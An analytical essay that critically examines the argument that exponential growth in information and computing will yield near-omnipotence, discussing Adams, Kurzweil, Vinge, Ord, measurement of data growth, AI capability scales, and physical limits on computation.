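# From exponential growth in information to omnipotence: the singularity argument and its critics

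## The argument and its five premises

Several writers have argued that technical progress grows exponentially and will give humans or their machines nearly unlimited knowledge and power by a date that can be calculated from the growth rate. Many people now call this idea the technological singularity, a later term that also covers other claims. The American historian Henry Adams gave an early and unusually frank version of the argument in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography in which he used coal to measure the progress of a whole civilisation.

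Adams roughly estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving that figure for each earlier decade gives 234 horsepower in 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough for his purposes. He wrote that if progress kept up the pace it had held since 1800, Americans alive in 2000 would all be able to control "unlimited power", think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine, and be "a sort of God" compared with any former creature.

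Adams recalled that fifty years earlier scientists had taken for granted that the doubling could not last, and that two generations had waited with John Stuart Mill for a stationary period to follow the burst of new power. Radium then provided evidence that atoms hold enormous stores of energy. Adams took this to mean that force was inexhaustible, so he expected the doubling to continue. But he was less sure than the line about God suggests. He wrote in the same chapter that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it "must reach its limits of growth", and that if science went on doubling its complexities every ten years, even mathematics would soon give way. He granted that only more years could show whether the law held good.

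Adams's reasoning comes apart into five steps, and later versions that start from computers instead of coal go through much the same ones:

1. Some measure of information, computation or power has grown exponentially.
2. The growth will continue.
3. It will reach an unlimited or near-maximal level by a date that one can calculate.
4. As information grows, knowledge grows in proportion.
5. Knowledge gives its holders power over the world to match.

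Adams began with power in the engineer's sense, so his difficulty was extending the argument from coal to minds. He had a growth rate for the volume of heat that society used but none for its intensity, so he made the connection by adopting the ten-year figure for intensity as well, "for convenience". The step from information to knowledge also applies a rate measured for one quantity to another, but on a larger scale.

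The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises can also be partly true. If knowledge grows with information but much more slowly, the argument still implies a great deal of knowledge, but it would arrive later than claimed and would not be unlimited.

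### Exponential growth, and where the dates come from

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every unit of time. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T).

Textbooks often write the same curve as x(t) = x₀e^(kt), where k is the growth rate and the doubling time T is ln 2 / k, or about 0.693/k. Power that doubles every ten years grows by about 7.2% a year. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion.

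For Adams, the ten doublings between 1900 and 2000 gave the American of 2000 about 1,000 times the power of 1900. That is a large but finite amount, and the formula gives a finite value for every other date too. If nothing stops the growth, power will eventually pass any given level, but it will never become unlimited. The curve also has no bend that marks the start of its steep part. The apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph, and stretching the vertical axis moves it to an earlier year.

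So a date has to come from either a threshold that the forecaster picks or a law of growth faster than the exponential. Adams tried a faster law in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay that he signed on January 1, 1909 and that his brother Brooks published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed, by analogy with a law of squares in electricity, that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gives way in 1600 to a mechanical phase of 300 years. An electric phase of about 17 years then runs to 1917, and a last, "ethereal" phase of about four years brings thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams added that if the mechanical phase lasted a hundred years longer, thought would reach its limit in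 about 2025.

These dates depend on the unit of time. If we measure the mechanical phase as 3,600 months instead of 300 years, the electric phase lasts 60 months and the ethereal phase about eight, so thought reaches its limit in 1905, more than three years before Adams signed the essay. The rule also sets no end to the series. Repeated square roots of a number of years approach one year, not zero, so the phases could continue forever. The series stops in 1921 because Adams names no further phase. He also gave the phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296, each the square of the last. He treated the next value, 1,296 squared, as "equivalent to a straight line to infinity", although it is only about 1.7 million.

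Adams thought that at the limit the current of thought might cease to flow, in a long stationary period of the kind Mill had foreseen, or that man might go on to control "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". He left it to physicists to find the right formula and put proper values into it.

### From bits to power

The last two premises join quantities that everyday speech tends to merge. Information, in the sense that has a unit, is the amount of data that someone stores, sends or processes. The unit is the bit, which settles one choice between two equally likely alternatives, and a count of bits takes no notice of meaning: a disk full of random digits holds as many as the same disk full of physics papers. Computation is the work that machines do on information, and forecasters usually count it in calculations per second. Knowledge is a grasp of what is true and why, and nobody has an agreed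 unit for it. Capability is what a person or a system can do when given a task. Power is the ability to change the world as one wishes. (Engineers use the same word for energy delivered per second, and Adams slid from their meaning to the wider one without remark.)

Weather forecasting shows how much the five can differ. Satellites send down more data each year, which is information, and larger computers run finer models on it, which is computation. A meteorologist who understands why storms turn has knowledge. A forecasting service that can predict a storm's position five days ahead has a capability, but none of these gives anyone the power to move the storm.

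Even the step from computation to capability worried Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who was one of the best-known advocates of the singularity. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity" and one that differs in kind "strong superhumanity". A graph of calculations per second can show weak superhumanity approaching, but it is much less useful for predicting strong superhumanity, which Vinge thought was the better guide to what would follow.

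### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition software, gives the fullest defence of the claims that this growth is occurring and that it will continue. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution. In both, the products of one stage serve as tools for the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Better tools shorten the next stage, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil grants that any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but he expects a new one to take over when it does.

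He also wrote the two loops down as equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to that knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Put the first into the second and the result is dW/dt = c₁c₂W, the equation for exponential growth. Now let spending on computers grow exponentially too, as N = N₀e^(gt), and let it multiply the rate at which knowledge accumulates, so that dW/dt = c₁c₂NW. The solution is

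W(t) = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂N₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

a double exponential, which has one exponential inside the exponent of another. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, which makes it super-exponential, yet it too stays finite on every date.

This model assumes the proportional step from computation to knowledge in its second equation. It also covers only knowledge of how to build computers, leaving out physics, medicine and everything else that an all-knowing being would know. The data that Kurzweil fits to the model are calculations per second for $1,000, so they test V but don't measure W. But in the same essay he described sufficient hardware as necessary but not enough for human-level intelligence, and he expected the missing software to come largely from the study of the human brain.

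Kurzweil has considerable evidence for the growth itself. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The earliest machines were electromechanical, so the trend is older than the transistor and does not depend on it.

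Kurzweil holds that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his best-known book, he repeats the essay's forecast that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, roughly a thousand times as much as the twentieth. The arithmetic is roughly right. A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years adds up to about 14,800 such years over a century, and counting each decade at its final rate gives about 20,500. But nobody can measure a year of progress the way one measures calculations, and Kurzweil supports the claim of acceleration with lists of historical milestones that get closer together toward the present.

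Information technology, on his account, advances faster still. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, says it doubles about every year, which gives a factor of a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. The 2001 essay estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Assuming such exponential growth, it predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, around 2049, and that the computing power of the whole human race would cost one cent by 2059.

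Some critics object that nobody can predict inventions. Kurzweil replies that nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in a gas either, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the gas very well. In the same way, the failures and successes of many projects could add up to a smooth curve. This is a good reply to the objection about individual inventions, but it leaves open whether the conditions that produced the curve, such as ever more money and engineers, will persist.

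Kurzweil's best-known date for the singularity is 2045. He chose it because he expected the nonbiological intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He picked this threshold himself, since the curve has no special points. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts finds it unclear why the transformation should wait for a factor of a billion when Kurzweil expects machines to reach the human level years earlier. It grants that the figure could help to set a latest date by which some disruption ought to have come.

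In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his date for the Singularity. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation. That is thirteen and a half doublings in roughly eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. This is much slower than the yearly doubling he had described in 2005, which would have produced an increase of about 260,000 times over the same period. In an interview in the NZ Herald, he cited a graph of 85 years of computing power per dollar as the reason the Singularity was only 20 years away.

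### Three senses of "singularity"

"Singularity", Kurzweil's term for what he predicts for 2045, has at least three meanings, and an argument for one may not support the others.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. Suppose that a quantity follows the curve 1/(t* − t), with t in years and t* set at the start of 2045. It equals 1 a year before that date, reaches 10 about five weeks before, and reaches 1,000 less than nine hours before. This is hyperbolic growth, the kind that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, and t* is its finite-time singularity. The model implies this date, but the world may not follow the model that far. Exponential growth has no finite-time singularity, because it stays finite at every date.

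"Singularity" can also mean an intelligence explosion, a term the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965 for a series of machines that each design a better one. Good's idea does not require infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that if AI systems keep improving their successors, their abilities could grow faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date.

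Vinge used "singularity" in yet another sense, to mean "a point where our old models must be discarded". He described science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. He expected superhuman intelligence to cause the singularity, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did not mean that any quantity would become infinite. John von Neumann apparently did not mean that either, judging by a remark from the 1950s that Vinge quotes as an earlier use of the word. In Stanislaw Ulam's paraphrase, von Neumann said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge read this as a comment on ordinary progress.

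The idea of a wall across the future, beyond which forecasts fail, fits badly with a calculable date for godlike power. If forecasts fail beyond a certain point, so do forecasts of omnipotence, and progress could level off there as easily as it could continue. Vinge himself wrote that hardware might level off because nobody manages to automate the design work that further improvement needs. People would then live in a golden age that was also an end of progress. Adams had also noticed that understanding can fail without anything becoming infinite. He thought the average mind had lost the ability to follow science at some time between 1850 and 1900.

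Kurzweil uses a weaker version of the wall image. He compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. But he adds that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without visiting one, and that we can likewise reason about life after 2045. By 2024 he was describing the word "Singularity" as a metaphor for a change too great for our present intelligence to comprehend.

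Critics sometimes conflate the meanings of "singularity". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to a function that has shot off toward infinity, takes that function to be the rate of progress, and attributes to Kurzweil the claim that an exponential trend proves the Singularity inevitable. Kurzweil does call it inevitable, and in 2001 he thought that stopping it would require repealing capitalism. But the infinity comes from the word's history, and he has rejected it in print for more than twenty years.

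### Literal and moderate omnipotence

Read literally, "omniscience" means knowing every truth, and "omnipotence" means being able to do anything that is logically possible. On a moderate reading, they mean knowing and being able to do nearly everything that the laws of physics allow. For example, a literally omnipotent being could send a message faster than light, since this involves no contradiction, but moderate omnipotence doesn't require that ability because current physics rules it out.

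On the literal reading, omniscience requires knowing infinitely many truths, since arithmetic alone contains infinitely many. A finite store of bits can list only finitely many of them, so exponential growth cannot produce literal omniscience by any date. The moderate reading requires only a very high finite level of knowledge, together with some idea of where the maximum lies.

It would be unfair to attribute a doctrine of infinite power to Adams, although his phrase "unlimited power" sounds literal. His phrase about God is comparative ("compared with any former creation of nature"), and his doubts about limits of growth appear in the same chapter.

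Kurzweil has repeatedly rejected the literal reading. In the 2001 essay he wrote that growth rates would remain finite, and that evolution moves toward our conception of God without ever quite reaching it. In the epilogue to *The Singularity is Near* (2005) he denied that computation, memory or anything else measurable would become infinite. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord quotes, he gave the reason that it is hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He therefore preferred the growth equation dA/dt = kA log A, in which A is the level of ability, to steeper ones that reach infinity on a definite date. This equation produces a double exponential, the same kind of curve as in his 2001 model.

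Some of Kurzweil's other sentences come closer to the literal reading. In 2001 he wrote that matter saturated with intelligence could manipulate matter and energy "to do whatever it wants", overcome gravity and create the universe it wants, though it would still nominally follow the laws of physics. In the 2005 epilogue he goes further and imagines a civilisation that founds new universes and so becomes capable of "exceeding any specific finite level", but he labels this speculative. Given endless time and room, a plain exponential would also exceed any finite level while remaining finite at every date.

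So Kurzweil holds the moderate reading, and he places its fulfilment well after 2045. He estimates the capacity of all human brains together at about 10²⁶ calculations per second and expects a billion times that, 10³⁵, in 2045. He expects 10⁶⁰ in 2099. He puts the capacity of the universe to support intelligence at about 10⁹⁰, or 10¹²⁰ if certain speculative theories are right. Even at the end of this century, then, civilisation would have about 10⁻³⁰ of the capacity he thinks physics permits, and it would need about a hundred more doublings to reach 10⁹⁰. He wrote in 2001 that the limits would become an issue "within a couple of centuries". Citing 2045 as the year of near-omnipotence therefore confuses two different events.

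Vinge argued in 1993 that minds greater than ours will come unless machine intelligence proves impossible or hardware stops improving. He said less about their power than about our inability to foresee what they will do.

Ord is not sure whether anyone who works on these models believes that a real quantity will become infinite, and he expects every such model to stop matching reality before that happens. He adds that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because it would have to run experiments to learn things, could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Yet he notes that people discussing self-improving AI sometimes assume, without saying so, that the improvement stops only at the limits of intelligence, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. People who would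 not defend the literal reading as a forecast therefore still use it as a modelling shortcut.

One defence of the moderate claim does not rely on infinity. Ord points out that a growth model that fits for only a few years can still cover a huge range of ability, if growth is fast enough during those years and the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Proving that nothing in a finite world becomes infinite would not rule this out. A critic has to show that the growth stops early, or that more computation brings much less knowledge and power than Kurzweil supposes.

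## What the growth curves measure

The first premise is the easiest of the five to test, since people can count bits and calculations. The most thorough count is *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which covers 1986 to 2007, when the world went digital. It tracked 60 technologies, including books, vinyl records, X-ray films, hard disks and mobile phones, and estimated the capacity of each from more than 1,100 sources. It then calculated how much space the contents would take up under the best available compression, so that a song counts the same in an efficient format as in a wasteful one.

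Other researchers have measured how much information people consume rather than how much their machines can handle. *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* (Hilbert, 2015) compares the world figures with one such count for the United States. The growth rates below come from these two works, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
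|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of information Americans consumed | 1980–2008 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Bytes Americans consumed | 1980–2008 | 5.4% | 13 years |
| World broadcasting | 1986–2007 | 6% | 12 years |
| World data storage | 1986–2007 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| World two-way telecommunication | 1986–2007 | 28% | 2.8 years |
| World general-purpose computing | 1986–2007 | 58% | 1.5 years |

All of these quantities grew, but the slowest took 18 times as long to double as the fastest. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) found that broadcasting grew only about as fast as the world economy, though television alone accounted for more than nine-tenths of the bits that technology carried from place to place. They also found that the share of computing done by general-purpose machines fell from 41% to 3%, with graphics cards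 and the small chips inside cars and kitchen appliances doing the rest.

The choice of what to count affects both the measured amount of information and its growth rate. For the year 2000, one inventory found four exabytes of unique information (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes), while Hilbert and López put the world's capacity to store and communicate information at about 1,200 exabytes. Japan's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications began a census of information in the 1970s, measuring it in bits. Its officials felt that counting in bits undervalued text relative to pictures and sound, so they switched to words and counted a minute of television as 1,320 words.

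The newest figures for data volume come from IDC, a market-research firm that counts all data created or copied in a year. Its total was 33 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes) for 2018, according to Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says*, and 64.2 for 2020, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2021). Larini (2026), IDC's chief executive, gives 6.9 petabytes per second for 2025 in *Flying Blind*, or about 218 zettabytes over the year, and forecasts 17.1 petabytes per second for 2029. Growth was therefore about 31% a year from 2018 to 2025 and is forecast to be about 25% a year from 2025 to 2029. Larini adds that only one-tenth of the data is original. Most of the data also disappears quickly because storage is not keeping up. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) describes the expansion of storage as marked by "uncertainty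 and restraint".

Computing for AI grows much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the amount of new AI computing capacity installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the record in electrical power at ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing per unit of power rose by only about 43% a year, so most of the growth came from building larger data centres.

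Kurzweil's argument relies on growth in computing per dollar, not total computing. Total computing can double every seven months because investors are putting in more money, while the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles only about every sixteen months.

### Whether the growth is exponential

Anyone can compute an average growth rate from two points, so a rate alone doesn't show that a curve is exponential. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape. They took six series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, some of them adjusted for cost, and five of the six reach back to the nineteenth century, to punch cards and mechanical calculators. They kept only the machines that set a record in their day and fitted the curve

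y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are numbers that the data determine. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, and the growth is hyperbolic.

In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, so the growth had been faster than exponential. Nagy and colleagues then tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, with faster growth after it. The pair scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to settle which curve was right, so growth may have sped up smoothly or switched once to a faster exponential rate.

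Some people who looked at the same history saw changes in the growth rate. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray described three successive growth curves for computing per dollar, which he said doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960. Kurzweil says it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, so even the early data are open to dispute.

The result of Nagy and colleagues supports Kurzweil more than a plain exponential would have. But they fitted past data without testing the fit on later years, and they warned that such fits are unreliable guides to the future. Doubling times have since stopped shrinking in some of the most obvious places to check. Kurzweil's own figures for computing per dollar show a slower pace after 2005 than he had described that year. The slowdown began earlier in memory chips. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information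 technology* (2014) reports that the capacity of a new chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Annual growth fell from 59% to 41% to 19%.

### The claim that knowledge doubles

A popular claim about growth, made without counting bits, is that human knowledge doubles every so many years, months or hours. It goes back to the American designer Buckminster Fuller. In *Critical Path* (1981), he took all human knowledge in the year 1 as one unit and estimated that it took about 1,500 years to double. He put the next two doublings at 250 and 150 years, for a total of eight units by 1900. Later retellings extend the series to a doubling every 25 years by the end of the Second World War, every 13 months today and, in a figure often attributed to IBM, every 12 hours in the near future.

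Nobody can measure how much people knew in the year 1, so there is no way to check whether they knew twice as much in 1500. The 12-hour doubling time is easier to check. A store of information that began with a single bit and doubled every 12 hours would, after 133 days, hold more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Even IDC's total, nine-tenths of which is copies, has taken about two and a half years to double.

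People probably still make the claim because data volumes do double every few years, and they repeat the figure with "knowledge" in place of "data". Gray warned against this in 1999, writing that the doubling held for the technology while the scientific output of his own field doubled much more slowly.

Counts that come closer to measuring knowledge show different growth curves, depending on what is counted. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, plotted American patents and found exponential growth since about 1860. But the number of distinct technology codes on those patents, a rough measure of how many kinds of technology exist, grew linearly up to 1980.

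### Milestones from the origin of life to the computer

Kurzweil relies on milestones to show acceleration before computers existed. A chart in *The Six Epochs* runs from the origin of life through mammals, spoken language, writing and printing to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes in powers of ten. The points fall near a straight line, from gaps of a billion years or more down to gaps of a few decades.

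Bellina and colleagues fitted a formula to a set of "canonical milestones" of this kind, which begins with the formation of the Milky Way. If t is the calendar year, milestones arrive at a yearly rate of

2.054 / (2029 − t).

The rate is one divided by the gap between neighbouring milestones, and each gap is about half the time then remaining until 2029. Two billion years ago the next milestone was about a billion years off, and 2,000 years ago it was about a thousand years off. About three or four milestones therefore occur each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold. A second list of milestones gave nearly the same formula, with 2027 in place of 2029.

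One explanation for this regularity is that people list recent events in finer detail. Geologists write about eras, historians about centuries and journalists about years. Anyone who writes down three or four events from each tenfold stretch of the past, because memory and records supply about that much detail, will get a straight line on Kurzweil's axes whatever happened. The same pattern appears if someone lists events from their own life, such as a graduation ten years ago, a new job last year, a birthday two months ago, a trip last week, dinner yesterday and a phone call an hour ago. The gaps shrink from nine years to less than a day, and on a log-log plot the person's life appears to be approaching a singularity at about the time they wrote the list.

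The choice of axes contributes to the line. If the next milestone has already happened, the gap between an event and that milestone cannot be longer than the time since the event. On a chart that spans ten powers of ten, this limit alone keeps the points for recent events low.

If the mundane explanation is right, later lists of milestones should converge on later dates. In 1909, Adams calculated a date of 1921 using phases that shortened by a different rule, while the fits by Bellina and colleagues give 2027 and 2029. This is weak support because it rests on one old case, and Adams also allowed for a date of about 2025 under another assumption.

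Kurzweil answered the charge of picking convenient events by plotting fifteen lists together, from sources that included an encyclopaedia, a natural history museum and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists agree well enough to show that he did not invent the trend. Comparing them can correct individual compilers' errors, but it does little to answer the objection about detail, because the compilers were all modern people who worked from much the same record, and that record is less detailed for older periods.

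One of the lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, who had gathered thirteen sets of milestones for a paper in 2002. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them and preferred the logistic one, in which the rate of change had already peaked. He later argued that innovation was slowing by the late 2010s.

Some of the acceleration is surely real. The design of stone hand axes changed little over a million years, while tools have changed greatly in the past century alone. That comparison doesn't depend on anyone's list, but the slope of the line does, and so does any date a reader takes from it. Bellina and colleagues themselves warn against using their fitted values for long-term prediction.

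### One record, three shapes

Even with perfect data, whether progress looks exponential can depend on the scale. Chess gives a clean example, because its Elo ratings have an exact meaning. If a draw counts as half a win, the difference between two players' ratings fixes the odds that the stronger one wins:

odds = 10^(rating difference / 400).

For decades the best chess programs gained Elo rating points at a fairly steady pace. Suppose a program starts with the same rating as a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year while the grandmaster's rating stays constant. Its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against the grandmaster grow exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years. They reach 10 to 1 after eight years, 100 to 1 after sixteen and 1,000 to 1 after twenty-four. Over the same period, its share of the points in their games rises from 50% to 91%, then to 99% and 99.9%, so on a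 chart of that share its progress seems to level off.

All three charts describe the same games. If playing strength is defined so that doubling it doubles a player's odds against every opponent, then an Elo rating is a logarithm of strength, and a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in strength.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) accepts up to a point that the odds of winning are the true measure of skill, since being good at a game comes close to meaning winning it. But the best chess programs now never lose to a human, which would make their odds infinite, and few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They win mostly by not making mistakes, and partly by finding moves that no human would find.

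### No equal units for AI

Gregory Lewis's August 2026 essay extends the problem to all measures of AI capability. Saying that progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale with equal units, on which the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. Saying that capability doubles also requires a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point where water freezes.

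A test score has equal units and a zero if we care only about the score itself. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten right scores 50% more than one who gets four, but it would be silly to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics. Lewis thinks that the order of the scores usually carries over to ability, so the pupil with six is probably the better one, but the size of the gap does not carry over.

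More elaborate measures move the difficulty into their assumptions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines about 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, taken by about 200 models. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic S-curve. With α set to 1, this curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Those values come from the choice of curve. Lewis points out that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the benchmark data about as well, and it would space the models differently.

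On this index, AI has improved roughly linearly, while time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model can complete, have grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes. On the tests behind the time horizons, each gain of six percentage points in raw score corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. Lewis suspects that the horizons grow exponentially because the time people need for tasks grows exponentially as the tasks get harder.

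Lewis argues that minutes of time horizon aren't equal units of capability, because treating them that way leads to an absurd result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that the argument may be unfair, since under a stricter standard of success the update adds only 40% as much as all earlier progress. But the same problem arises with any exponential, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

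A defender of exponential progress can accept the odd result and reply that capability may really multiply, while our impressions of it are logarithmic, as our impressions of loudness are. Lewis takes this reply seriously but points out that it makes the human range enormous. If a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate becomes many orders of magnitude better at mathematics, then an AI system could be a hundred times better than the average expert at something and still be nowhere near the best human. This is awkward for the argument about omnipotence, because the scale that makes progress exponential also puts the goal much further away.

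Claims of a slowdown are no better supported. Scores on an old test level off as they approach 100% because they cannot go higher. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, another post on the subject, similarly criticizes people who look for speed-ups and inflection points in plots of benchmark scores. New tests can distort the curve in either direction, depending on how finely they separate the models. Both the index and the time horizons seem to show AI speeding up in 2024, and many people took the agreement as confirmation. Lewis suggests that the two may have the same flaw, because both rely on tests of multi-step reasoning at the point where models trained for such reasoning appear. He calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, because real acceleration would look much the same.

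A reader commenting on Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objected that even temperature is a less tidy measure than Lewis implies, because one degree is much harder to remove near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers still manage by asking narrower questions, and Lewis recommends something similar for AI. Someone who wants to know whether AI threatens computer security can look at incidents and insurance premiums. For AI as a whole, Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad summary, although they lag behind the technology and also depend on many other things.

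Another way around the problem is to model the computational efficiency of AI, which does have equal units and a zero. Ord, who calls measuring intelligence "extremely thorny", notes that recent models of self-improving AI often do this. He adds that such models then describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and do not model the intelligence explosion itself. A system ten times as efficient as its predecessor can match it with a tenth of the computing, but Lewis notes that it need not be ten times as capable when both get the same amount.

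## Physical limits on information and computation

The second premise is that the growth will continue. One objection is that every computer is a physical object, which needs energy, takes up room and cannot send signals faster than light. Physicists have used these facts to calculate limits that apply to any computer, including kinds not yet invented. Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated several of these limits in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. He described Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years, as "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and expected it to break down at some point.

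### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T releases an amount of heat of at least

E = k_B T ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin) the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

The limit follows from the basic laws of motion, which never merge two different states of the world into one. Erasing a bit leaves a memory cell at 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. The difference between the two cases must therefore remain outside the cell, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

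Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT operation loses none, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND operation can lose information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps, so computing need not use up energy in principle. In practice, as Lloyd points out, every computer makes errors, and clearing them uses at least k_B T ln 2 of energy per bit.

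Present chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list the energy for switching one logic gate as 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's figure. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a lower range, 1,000 to a million times. It puts the gap for a whole language model at a factor of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, because the model performs about 10¹² arithmetic operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), and each involves many erasures. Programmers could close some of that larger gap without better chips if they found ways to produce a token with fewer operations.

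### Speed, memory and the one-kilogram computer

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit, but a speed limit remains. The Margolus–Levitin theorem, named after two physicists, states that a quantum system with average energy E (measured from its lowest possible energy) needs at least

Δt = πħ / 2E

to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd treats each elementary logical operation as a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for every joule. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly. The computer has to contain this energy but does not have to use it up.

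Memory has its own ceiling. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, that is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Adding energy to a region raises the bound until the region collapses into a black hole, which holds exactly the maximum. The most that any region can store therefore grows with its surface area, not its volume.

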